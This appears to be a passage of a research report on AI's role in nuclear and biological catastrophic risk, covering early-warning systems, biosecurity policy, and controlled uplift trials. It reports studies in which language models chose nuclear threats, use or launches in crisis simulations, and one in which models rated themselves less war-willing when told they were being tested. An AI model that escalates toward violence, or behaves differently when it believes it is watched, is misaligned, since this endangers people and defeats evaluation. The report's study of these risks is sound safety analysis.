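The classifier's accuracy on a few hundred prompts is weak evidence of how it would perform across millions of conversations, nearly all of them harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and that a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would still raise about ten false alarms for every dangerous conversation, so people would have to review what it flags. A test with about 300 prompts is also too small to measure an error rate that low. The classifier is a sensible precaution, but controls on nuclear material probably do more to stop a small group, and neither measure affects existing arsenals.

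### Early warning and the time to decide

In their chapter *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves in the near term, given their cost and the numbers countries could produce. They saw much more potential for catastrophe in AI used in or around nuclear forces. They set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths, well below the 10 million that other writers often use.

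A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so leaders who receive a warning may have only minutes to decide what to do. AI could help them. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman, an arms manufacturer, was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to identify likely missiles. Other software could detect faulty sensors, which matters because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But a system that correctly detects a launch may lack the political context needed to determine whether the launch is an attack.

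The best-known false alarm came in 1983, when a Soviet computer system reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report was wrong and did not pass it on as an attack. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) doubts that officers will always be so sceptical. People who work with automated systems tend to trust them too much and overlook problems the systems have not flagged, a pattern known as automation bias.

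Automation bias could cancel out the benefit of better sensors. The danger from false alarms depends on how many there are and how likely people are to act on each one. If better software halved the number of false alarms, but officers became three times as likely to act on each one, the danger would rise by half. These numbers are invented, and the effect could just as well go the other way, but a lower error rate alone does not show that a warning system has become safer.

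A recent incident shows how an AI's mistake can spread even when the launch system contains no AI. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), relaying a CNN report, US forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because intelligence indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Officials found the error and called off the operation, but according to Keating, military planes were already in the air. One source told CNN that the intelligence report "almost started a war". CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and nobody has explained publicly how the analyst used the chatbot, so it is hard to know how close the two countries came to fighting.

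Formal promises of human control cover only the final decision. In November 2024 China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this a valuable first step. It also reports that the Pentagon is adopting AI mainly for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and that nuclear operations are a low priority. But the mistake about the Chinese ship arose in intelligence analysis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that human control may mean little if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they cannot keep up without it. It recommends independent reviews of nuclear systems, updated to cover AI.

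If a computer does in one minute an analysis that used to take ten, a leader gains nine minutes to think. That gain disappears if the other side also moves faster, or if commanders come to expect an immediate answer. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers both outcomes for conflicts that start among smaller states and draw in larger ones. It rates AI as "somewhat likely" to make war between great powers more probable, but leaves several objections unresolved, including that AI may help crisis management as much as it harms it.

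### Finding hidden forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. A state is less likely to attack if it expects the other side to hit back with weapons that survive, so countries hide missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. AI could weaken deterrence by combining data from many sensors to find those missiles.

To avoid nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy practically all of a country's hidden launchers. If the country has ten, and the attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent. At 99 percent per launcher, it rises to about 90 percent. An attacker with very good tracking would therefore still probably face retaliation, and the odds shift sharply in the attacker's favor only when tracking is almost perfect.

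The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to track nuclear weapons, even by an AI far more capable than humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites his view but points out that a government that mistakenly believes its weapons are about to become vulnerable may still be quicker to use them in a crisis. The paper also suggests that a government might risk nuclear war if it expected AI to give a rival a decisive advantage, as the United States risked war in the Cuban missile crisis. That expectation would raise the danger even before anyone had connected AI to a weapon.

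### Crisis simulations with language models

Several research teams have asked language models what they would do in a nuclear crisis. The newest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. It varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered each version five times, producing about 380,000 answers in total.

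About half the scenarios concerned escalation. The possible answers were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and almost all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers and none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. In separate scenarios about whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons, at least 99 percent of each model's answers were against it.

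The models often answered the same prompt differently when asked again, so an official who repeated a question could get quite different advice. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and in 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Averaged across the models, the nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States, though Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

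*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether nine language models would launch a nuclear strike at the end of a fictional contest. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. Four models launched in at least 83 percent of runs under every condition. Claude Opus 4.6, when prompted in English, launched in 90 percent of runs if its side was losing, but never if its side was level or ahead. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate fell from 93 to 37 percent when it was told to reason in Japanese instead of English, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Because launching was the winning move and the scenarios never mentioned civilians, the high rates partly measure how literally a model plays to win.

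Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, let three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. These are the shares of games in which each model reached each level:

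| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war only because of simulated accidents, though the actions it had chosen were already extreme. Gemini chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model made a concession, even when losing. The frequently quoted figure of 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, not the share in which either side used nuclear weapons.

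The newest study's figure of under 2 percent can't be compared directly with Payne's 64 to 86 percent, because the first is a share of single answers and the second is a share of whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them in about 28 percent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98<sup>16</sup>). Repetition therefore explains part of the gap. The rest may come from the different models, or from Payne's game, which had a winner and an opponent who kept escalating.

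Models may also respond differently when a prompt says they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to start a war. The average was about 21, but it fell to 7 when he added one sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Every model's average fell. The war in his scenarios was not specifically nuclear, and he does not conclude that the models were being deceptive. Still, the drop is a reason to put less trust in reassuring results when the test is recognizable as one.

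None of these studies can show how likely a real leader is to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the models, a real leader fears for family, answers to allies, and can ask for more information or open private talks instead of choosing from a list. The newest study has no human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China crisis exercise in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but it does not show whether leaders would follow a model's advice, ignore it, or use it to justify what they already wanted. The studies are more useful as evidence against relying on these models for such advice.

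### A risk factor for nuclear war

In the nuclear case, AI is mainly a risk factor, because people would decide to build or fire the weapons and the weapons would cause the deaths. AI could make that decision more likely by supplying a false assessment, shortening the time to check it, or making a government fear for its deterrent. It could also make the decision less likely by exposing false alarms, and public evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. Whether the resulting war would be existential depends on factors such as nuclear winter, not on whether AI helped start it.

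AI would be a direct cause of nuclear war if a system launched weapons on its own authority. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of the decision to launch. AI's role is harder to classify if an officer approves a launch because of a false AI warning. The warning would have helped cause the war, but the same error would do far less harm in a world without thousands of warheads.

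## How general technologies contribute to pathogen danger

Nuclear weapons require material that only large, specialised plants can produce, but pathogens occur in nature and copy themselves. Ordinary laboratories around the world also work with microbes routinely, so a dangerous biology project can be small and look much like medical research. Governments have fewer factories to watch, so protection depends more on people's laboratory skills, the institutions they work for, and their knowledge, which is the factor AI mostly affects.

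### Desk work and bench work

Biologists spend much of their time at a desk, reading earlier papers, planning experiments, analysing results and trying to work out why experiments failed. Language models can help with all of this. Anthropic gives two examples from ordinary science: the software company Benchling uses Claude to help researchers structure their data, and Biomni, an AI agent for biomedical research, uses it to speed up analysis and help design experiments.

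In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), the epidemiologists Katelyn Jetelina and Claire Dillavou agree that AI can speed up tasks that used to take years of training or a well-funded laboratory. But people still have to grow and handle organisms, and Jetelina and Dillavou expect that to remain true for the foreseeable future.

Some laboratory skills are hard to write down. Two people can follow the same instructions and get different results because one has learned from practice what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. An AI model that helps with a failed experiment has to rely on what the person reports or photographs, and a beginner may miss an important detail. Scientists also depend on institutions for equipment, materials, money and experienced colleagues. Those colleagues, and the institution's safety officers, may ask what a project is for.

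If a share *k* of a project is desk work, and AI makes that part *s* times as fast, the time needed falls to this fraction of the original:

(1 − *k*) + *k*/*s*

Suppose desk work takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast. Desk work then takes 10 percent of the original time, so the whole project takes 70 percent. Even if AI did the desk work instantly, the project would still take 60 percent. The saving could be larger, because better planning may also mean fewer failed experiments.

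This arithmetic measures acceleration, but the same help could be uplift for someone who has a laboratory and doesn't understand the science. Jetelina and Dillavou list as an open question how much of the difficulty is knowledge and how much is bench skill, equipment and the time needed for repeated attempts. Researchers have run controlled trials to find out.

### General and specialised models

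A general language model learns mostly from text and answers questions in plain language. A specialised biological model learns from data such as protein structures or genetic sequences and produces predictions or designs. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Users need some expertise to ask such a model a useful question and judge the answer.

Language models tend to help newcomers by explaining a field to them, while specialised models tend to help experts by giving them results that nobody had before. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that a Stanford team used generative AI to design a synthetic virus, the first time anyone had used it to create an organism not seen in nature. The paper also describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom thought that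 AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Those experts worried most about less skilled actors, so their concern applies mainly to general models and agents. The survey records informed opinion and doesn't measure what the models can do.

The models also differ in who can restrict them. Companies usually run the most capable language models as a service, but many biological models come from universities, which publish them for anyone to use. Bettelheim and Owens summarise a warning from researchers at six universities that developers often release biological models without even a basic safety assessment.

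A study by the research organisation RAND reached a similar view of where the gaps are. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that drug companies already keep many of their tools and data private, and that she is more concerned about open ones. She also said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

AI agents are making the distinction between general and specialised technologies less sharp. An agent built on a general model can run specialised software for its user, so the user needs less expertise. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed protein binders, which are molecules that attach to a chosen protein, for 14 targets. Designing a binder is an important step in developing many drugs. Anthropic doesn't offer this ability to general users of its most capable model. Some experts would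 prefer specialised systems that can't act as agents, because autonomy makes a system's behaviour harder to predict.

### The bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012

Biologists argued about dangerous research long before language models could help with it. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes a controversy that began in 2011, when scientists announced they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. The virus, H5N1, seldom infects people, but about half of the confirmed human cases have been fatal. If it spread easily from person to person, it could cause a terrible pandemic.

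Two teams had done the work, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States. Supporters argued that health authorities needed to know whether the virus could adapt to mammals, so they could watch wild and farmed birds for warning signs and prepare vaccines. Critics answered that a laboratory accident, or someone who copied the work, could start the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent.

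In December 2011, a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the two papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. The following month, influenza researchers announced a voluntary halt to such work, which lasted about a year. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in full. One problem with withholding the details was that nobody had a workable way to give them only to the scientists who needed them.

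The physicists who withheld fission papers in 1940 mainly wanted to keep them from Germany. Secrecy about the flu experiments would also have kept information from the researchers' colleagues in many countries who were trying to protect people from the same virus. The dispute came only after the experiments had produced the knowledge. Later rules tried to move the decision earlier, to when a government decides whether to fund the work.

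### US rules from 2012 to 2026

In March 2012, the US government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Federal agencies had to review projects that involved both one of 15 listed agents or toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy gave universities a similar duty.

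The government also treated gain-of-function research separately. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* defines it as the study of infectious agents or toxins altered to be more harmful, spread more easily or infect more kinds of host. Scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. The government stopped funding some of these studies in October 2014 and resumed funding them in December 2017 under a special review.

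The COVID-19 pandemic revived the argument over risky pathogen research, partly because the United States had funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. In May 2024, the White House revised its rules to require special reviews for more studies (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). People on both sides seemed fairly content. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus, though he disliked how little the public would learn about the reviews. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert who had warned against obstructing useful research, was also largely positive.

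The agreement had little effect. In May 2025, the month institutions were due to start following the new rules, President Trump ordered agencies to replace them and suspend funding for research that might be dangerous. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy.

The United States Government (2026) issued a policy, dated July 20, 2026, under which agencies may no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers seven kinds of outcome, such as making a biological agent more harmful or recreating an extinct one. The ban includes creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules. If a project only has the potential to produce such an outcome, an independent body reviews it, normally within 90 days, and the scientists must make any changes needed to keep the experiment outside the ban. Scientists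 or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced the policy in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and called it the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the older rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on the possible consequences of the research. A list is easy to follow, but it misses a harmless microbe that becomes dangerous in the laboratory. A rule about consequences can cover that case, but it requires scientists to forecast the results of an experiment they haven't done. Under the new policy, an outcome counts if experts would expect it with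 "non-trivial likelihood", and experts will often disagree about which outcomes meet that standard.

This time Lipsitch and Gronvall were both unhappy. Lipsitch thought agencies could apply the wording in ways that were "too permissive" or "too restrictive" (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall thought the government meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, supports strong oversight but warned that stopping some of this research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

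Some evidence supports their complaint. The Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden global catastrophe. Stopping research on it has a clear downside and probably does little for humanity's survival.

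The policy is not yet fully in operation. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes updated in November, research that NIH had already flagged would stay paused until NIH set out its own requirements. The ban covers only federal funding. The government is considering how to manage privately funded research, but says stopping all of it would require a new law.

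The ban mostly doesn't cover computer work. Scientists may use software to design a new biological agent unless the project involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The rules apply once a funding proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, instead, a group of agencies will monitor AI in biology.

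This exemption makes sense if bench work is the main obstacle, since it leaves scientists free to use AI and applies the controls when someone makes a physical organism. NIH is adding another control at that stage. By July 2027, the scientists it funds must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Such grant conditions reduce the danger of an accident in a publicly funded laboratory, but they do little about an attacker who doesn't apply for grants.

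### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of five cases in which biologists used the company's models for research with possible weapons value. All five involved people in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic says they were working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

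| Subject of the research | Possible benefit | Help that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Vaccines and treatments | Safeguards blocked a request to help write a grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| Bird flu | Earlier recognition of dangerous natural strains | Planning, analysis and editing, all on weaker models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox | Better understanding of how the viruses resist immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour |
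| Animal venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | A catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones |
| Toxins and a viral protein | Mostly new medicines, according to the researcher | Computer design work and progress reports |

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The company's safeguards had kept the work off its stronger models, and the company judged the help to be "primarily clerical". That judgement may be right, but the company was assessing its own product, and it counted help with research ideas and study design as clerical. Many scientists would call that part of the science. The project was also at a very early stage, so nobody can say how much the help affected its results.

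The orthopoxvirus application is easier to classify. The applicants said they had access to high-containment laboratories and planned to work with live viruses, so they could presumably have written a grant proposal themselves. Claude's help therefore probably counts as acceleration.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company didn't say how many had that potential. Anthropic chose the five published cases because they were notable, so they aren't evidence of how common such research is.

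Anthropic concludes from the cases that state-linked groups are doing significant dual-use research, want American models for it, and often avoid the company's controls. It does not take the cases as evidence that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent. Jetelina and Dillavou go further and describe the people in these cases as "trying to use AI to do harm", which Anthropic did not allege.

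### Koblentz's objection

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons and defence at George Mason University, told Gounder that the cases don't show whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. He prefers to call biology "multi-use", because the same work can serve civilian medicine, military defence or attack. The pathogens in the report are current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious by itself. A military institute's involvement doesn't prove there is a weapons programme either, since the American armed forces also study infectious diseases to protect their troops.

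The secrecy is more suspicious. Koblentz accepts that hiding one's identity can be a sign of a weapons programme, but it can also mean that a scientist wants the best tool available and lives in a country where the company won't sell it. To tell the difference, Koblentz would look at the researcher's earlier publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

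Anthropic partly agrees, citing the Soviet Union's secret Biopreparat programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist can therefore describe a project honestly and still be wrong about its purpose. The company also argues that open talk of causing harm usually comes from unsophisticated people, while capable ones make their requests look innocent. That is plausible, but it means that an innocent-looking request is weak evidence of intent either way.

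A short calculation shows how little a request may reveal. By Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, evidence changes the odds that a project serves a weapons programme as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | weapons work) / P(evidence | medical research)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one project in 10,000 on some virus serves a weapons programme. If weapons researchers and vaccine researchers are equally likely to ask a particular question, seeing it asked doesn't change the odds. If weapons researchers are twice as likely to ask it, the chance that the project serves a weapons programme rises only to about one in 5,000. Evidence about funding and affiliation that was 100 times as common in weapons work would, on its own, raise the chance from one in 10,000 to about one in 100, so about 99 in 100 such projects would still be legitimate.

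A developer usually can't tell the purpose of research from the topic or wording of a request. A responsible health service would want someone to study bird flu, orthopoxviruses and toxins, but a general model that speeds up this research helps whatever purpose it serves. The venom and toxin projects went largely unimpeded because Anthropic had built its biological filter mainly to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential. A stricter filter would have stopped these projects, but it would also have blocked much of the research into new painkillers.

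The company responds by offering its strongest biological abilities only to users it has checked, and by keeping enough data to detect misuse. This uses the kind of evidence Koblentz asks for, so it should work better than judging each message alone. It won't catch a weapons project inside a respectable institution. It is also voluntary, and other developers may not do the same. Gounder quotes a post in which Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points out that no US policy requires developers to evaluate such models for biological risks.

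### Vaccines and surveillance

Faster biological research has benefits even if no one ever uses a biological weapon, because natural diseases kill millions of people every year. Jetelina and Dillavou expect AI to help scientists understand a new virus, develop vaccines and treatments, and produce them in quantity. Doctors could also diagnose diseases faster and with more confidence.

Some of these gains will be smaller than the advances in design suggest. In January 2020, Moderna and NIH finalised the design of their COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it in December. An AI system that had designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months, most of which went on testing and manufacturing. The design was quick partly because scientists had spent years studying related viruses, which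 supports ASM's point about what would be lost by stopping pathogen research.

Earlier detection could matter more. If cases double every four days, a surveillance system that detects an outbreak 12 days sooner catches it at one-eighth the size. Health workers then have far fewer contacts to trace, and hospitals have more time to prepare. AI can help by finding unusual patterns in clinic reports or sewage samples, though people still have to collect the samples and act on the warnings. The same system works for natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attacks, so health workers can respond before they know the cause. RAND's study also treats such preparedness as a deterrent, since an attacker has less reason to release a pathogen that health services would quickly contain.

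Restrictions on AI can slow this defensive work. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that its tests show Fable 5, a model released in 2026, could give a malicious actor significant uplift. It also says the model can really help people developing treatments, and that it wants to give more of them access. None of the five biology cases involved Fable models. Guerra similarly proposes building large new collections of biological data with tiers of access, so that only legitimate scientists could see the datasets most open to misuse. Someone would still have to decide who counts as legitimate, and scientists at little-known laboratories may find that harder to prove than those at famous universities, even if they are more careful.

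## Uplift: how much the technology adds, and for whom

Restrictions on AI slow some medical research, so they are easier to justify if a model would add a lot to what an attacker could do without it. Uplift is the size of that addition, *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>, where *p*<sub>0</sub> is an actor's chance of success with the other means available and *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance with the technology. The same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without AI, so researchers randomly assign people to a group with AI or a group without it and compare the results.

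### The baseline, the actor and the task

Most trials of language models measure what a model adds to internet search, but Anthropic has used more than one baseline. When it explained the safeguards on Fable 5, it described uplift as capabilities that an actor "could not find anywhere else". In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the test results published with the model), it measured uplift against the tools available in 2023. A model that only matched a competitor's free model would provide no uplift under the first definition, but it might add a great deal to the tools of 2023.

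Both comparisons are useful. Today's alternatives are the right baseline for deciding whether withholding one model would make a difference. But if every developer compares its model only with the previous one, a large change can go unnoticed. If ten models in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20 percent, no single release looks dramatic, but the chance grows about sixfold (1.2<sup>10</sup> ≈ 6.2).

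Uplift also depends on the actor. A state laboratory can hire specialists, so specialist-level advice may only save it time. A student without such colleagues could gain more, but may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers. A model that explains a scientific paper well may also be little help to someone trying to keep cells alive.

### Ratios and extra successes

Suppose that 1,000 novices and ten trained scientists all attempt the same dangerous project, and AI improves everyone's chances. The numbers are invented.

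| | Novices | Trained scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.01% | 5% |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.04% | 8% |
| Ratio | 4 | 1.6 |
| Expected successes without AI | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected successes with AI | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Extra expected successes | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last row comes from multiplying the number of actors, *N*, by the change in each one's chance:

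extra expected successes = *N* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)

AI makes the novices four times as likely to succeed and the scientists only 1.6 times as likely, but it adds the same number of expected successes in both groups. The ratio doesn't reflect a group's starting chance of success or its size. If there were 10,000 novices, AI would add three expected successes among them, ten times as many as among the scientists.

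The expected number of successes also differs from the chance of at least one. If the attempts are independent, that chance rises from 9.5 to 33 percent for the novices and from 40 to 57 percent for the scientists. Someone trying to prevent any success would therefore worry somewhat more about the uplift to the novices in this example.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind. In the trial, 153 novices had access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The novices attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. Staff gave them goals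 but no instructions.

Seventy-seven of the 153 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The models ran without the companies' safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that AI helped more people finish.

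Other measures looked better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The gap in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues later divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started and go further, even though it did not help more of them finish in eight weeks.

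The trial's most quoted figure, a 1.42-fold improvement, comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing that few people had finished. The model pools all five tasks to estimate how much AI would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large improvement. Under the model, the probability that AI helps is about 86 percent. These results suggest that AI probably helped a little, and that an effect larger than 2.6-fold on a typical task was unlikely.

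The low success rates made the trial less informative than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI access made no difference.

The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways. Participants did not have to find a laboratory or buy materials, and they did each task separately instead of combining them into one project. But a real novice could take longer than eight weeks and use a newer model. The participants had models from the summer of 2025, more than a year older than those in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the result is not an estimate for today's models.

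A much smaller trial gave a more favourable result for AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a laboratory bench. They had to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

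If AI made no difference and four of ten people succeeded, a lead at least that large would still occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear. The paper gives totals of four successes with AI and three without after two attempts, but it describes only two in the internet group, one on each attempt.

Romero-Severson and colleagues present the trial as a pilot and argue that such studies should concentrate on how uplift happens, because statistical significance is so hard to reach. In preparatory sessions, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid that error, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. These observations are useful, but a policy that restricts medical research needs some estimate of the size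 of the effect, which detailed observation of ten people cannot provide.

### Novices at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks either with AI or without it, and most did only one. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

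Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to just over 17 percent with it, so people with AI were about 3.4 times as likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that number is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its chance divided by the chance that it doesn't happen, *p*/(1 − *p*), so the odds grow faster than the chance itself. The same odds ratio would take a person who starts at 50 percent only to 81 percent, which is 1.6 times as likely to be right.

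In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 5 percent on a virology test without AI and 28 percent with it, while experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22 percent. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

AI provided no uplift on one long virology task. People without it scored 58 percent and people with it scored 53 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups had received the published paper that the task was based on, so nobody needed AI to find it. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result, although they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from help in finding the right source, some of which a good librarian might also have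 provided.

Models working alone often did better than novices working with them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices with AI scored 25 percent. The novices sometimes overruled the models' correct answers or asked poor questions. But on one broad set of difficult questions, novices with AI beat every model working alone.

Nearly 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had been hard to overcome. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce misuse is too strong, because the participants were answering test questions, many of which look like ordinary biology. A request that ran from planning to the release of a pathogen would contain much more for a filter to detect.

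### Trained scientists

Early trials with trained scientists found little uplift. In 2024 RAND compared attack plans people wrote with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference. That year OpenAI also tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. The model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and neither change was statistically significant. These studies are now mostly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's.

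For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience 16 working hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult virus. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined it.

| Who wrote the procedure | Procedures | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
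| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

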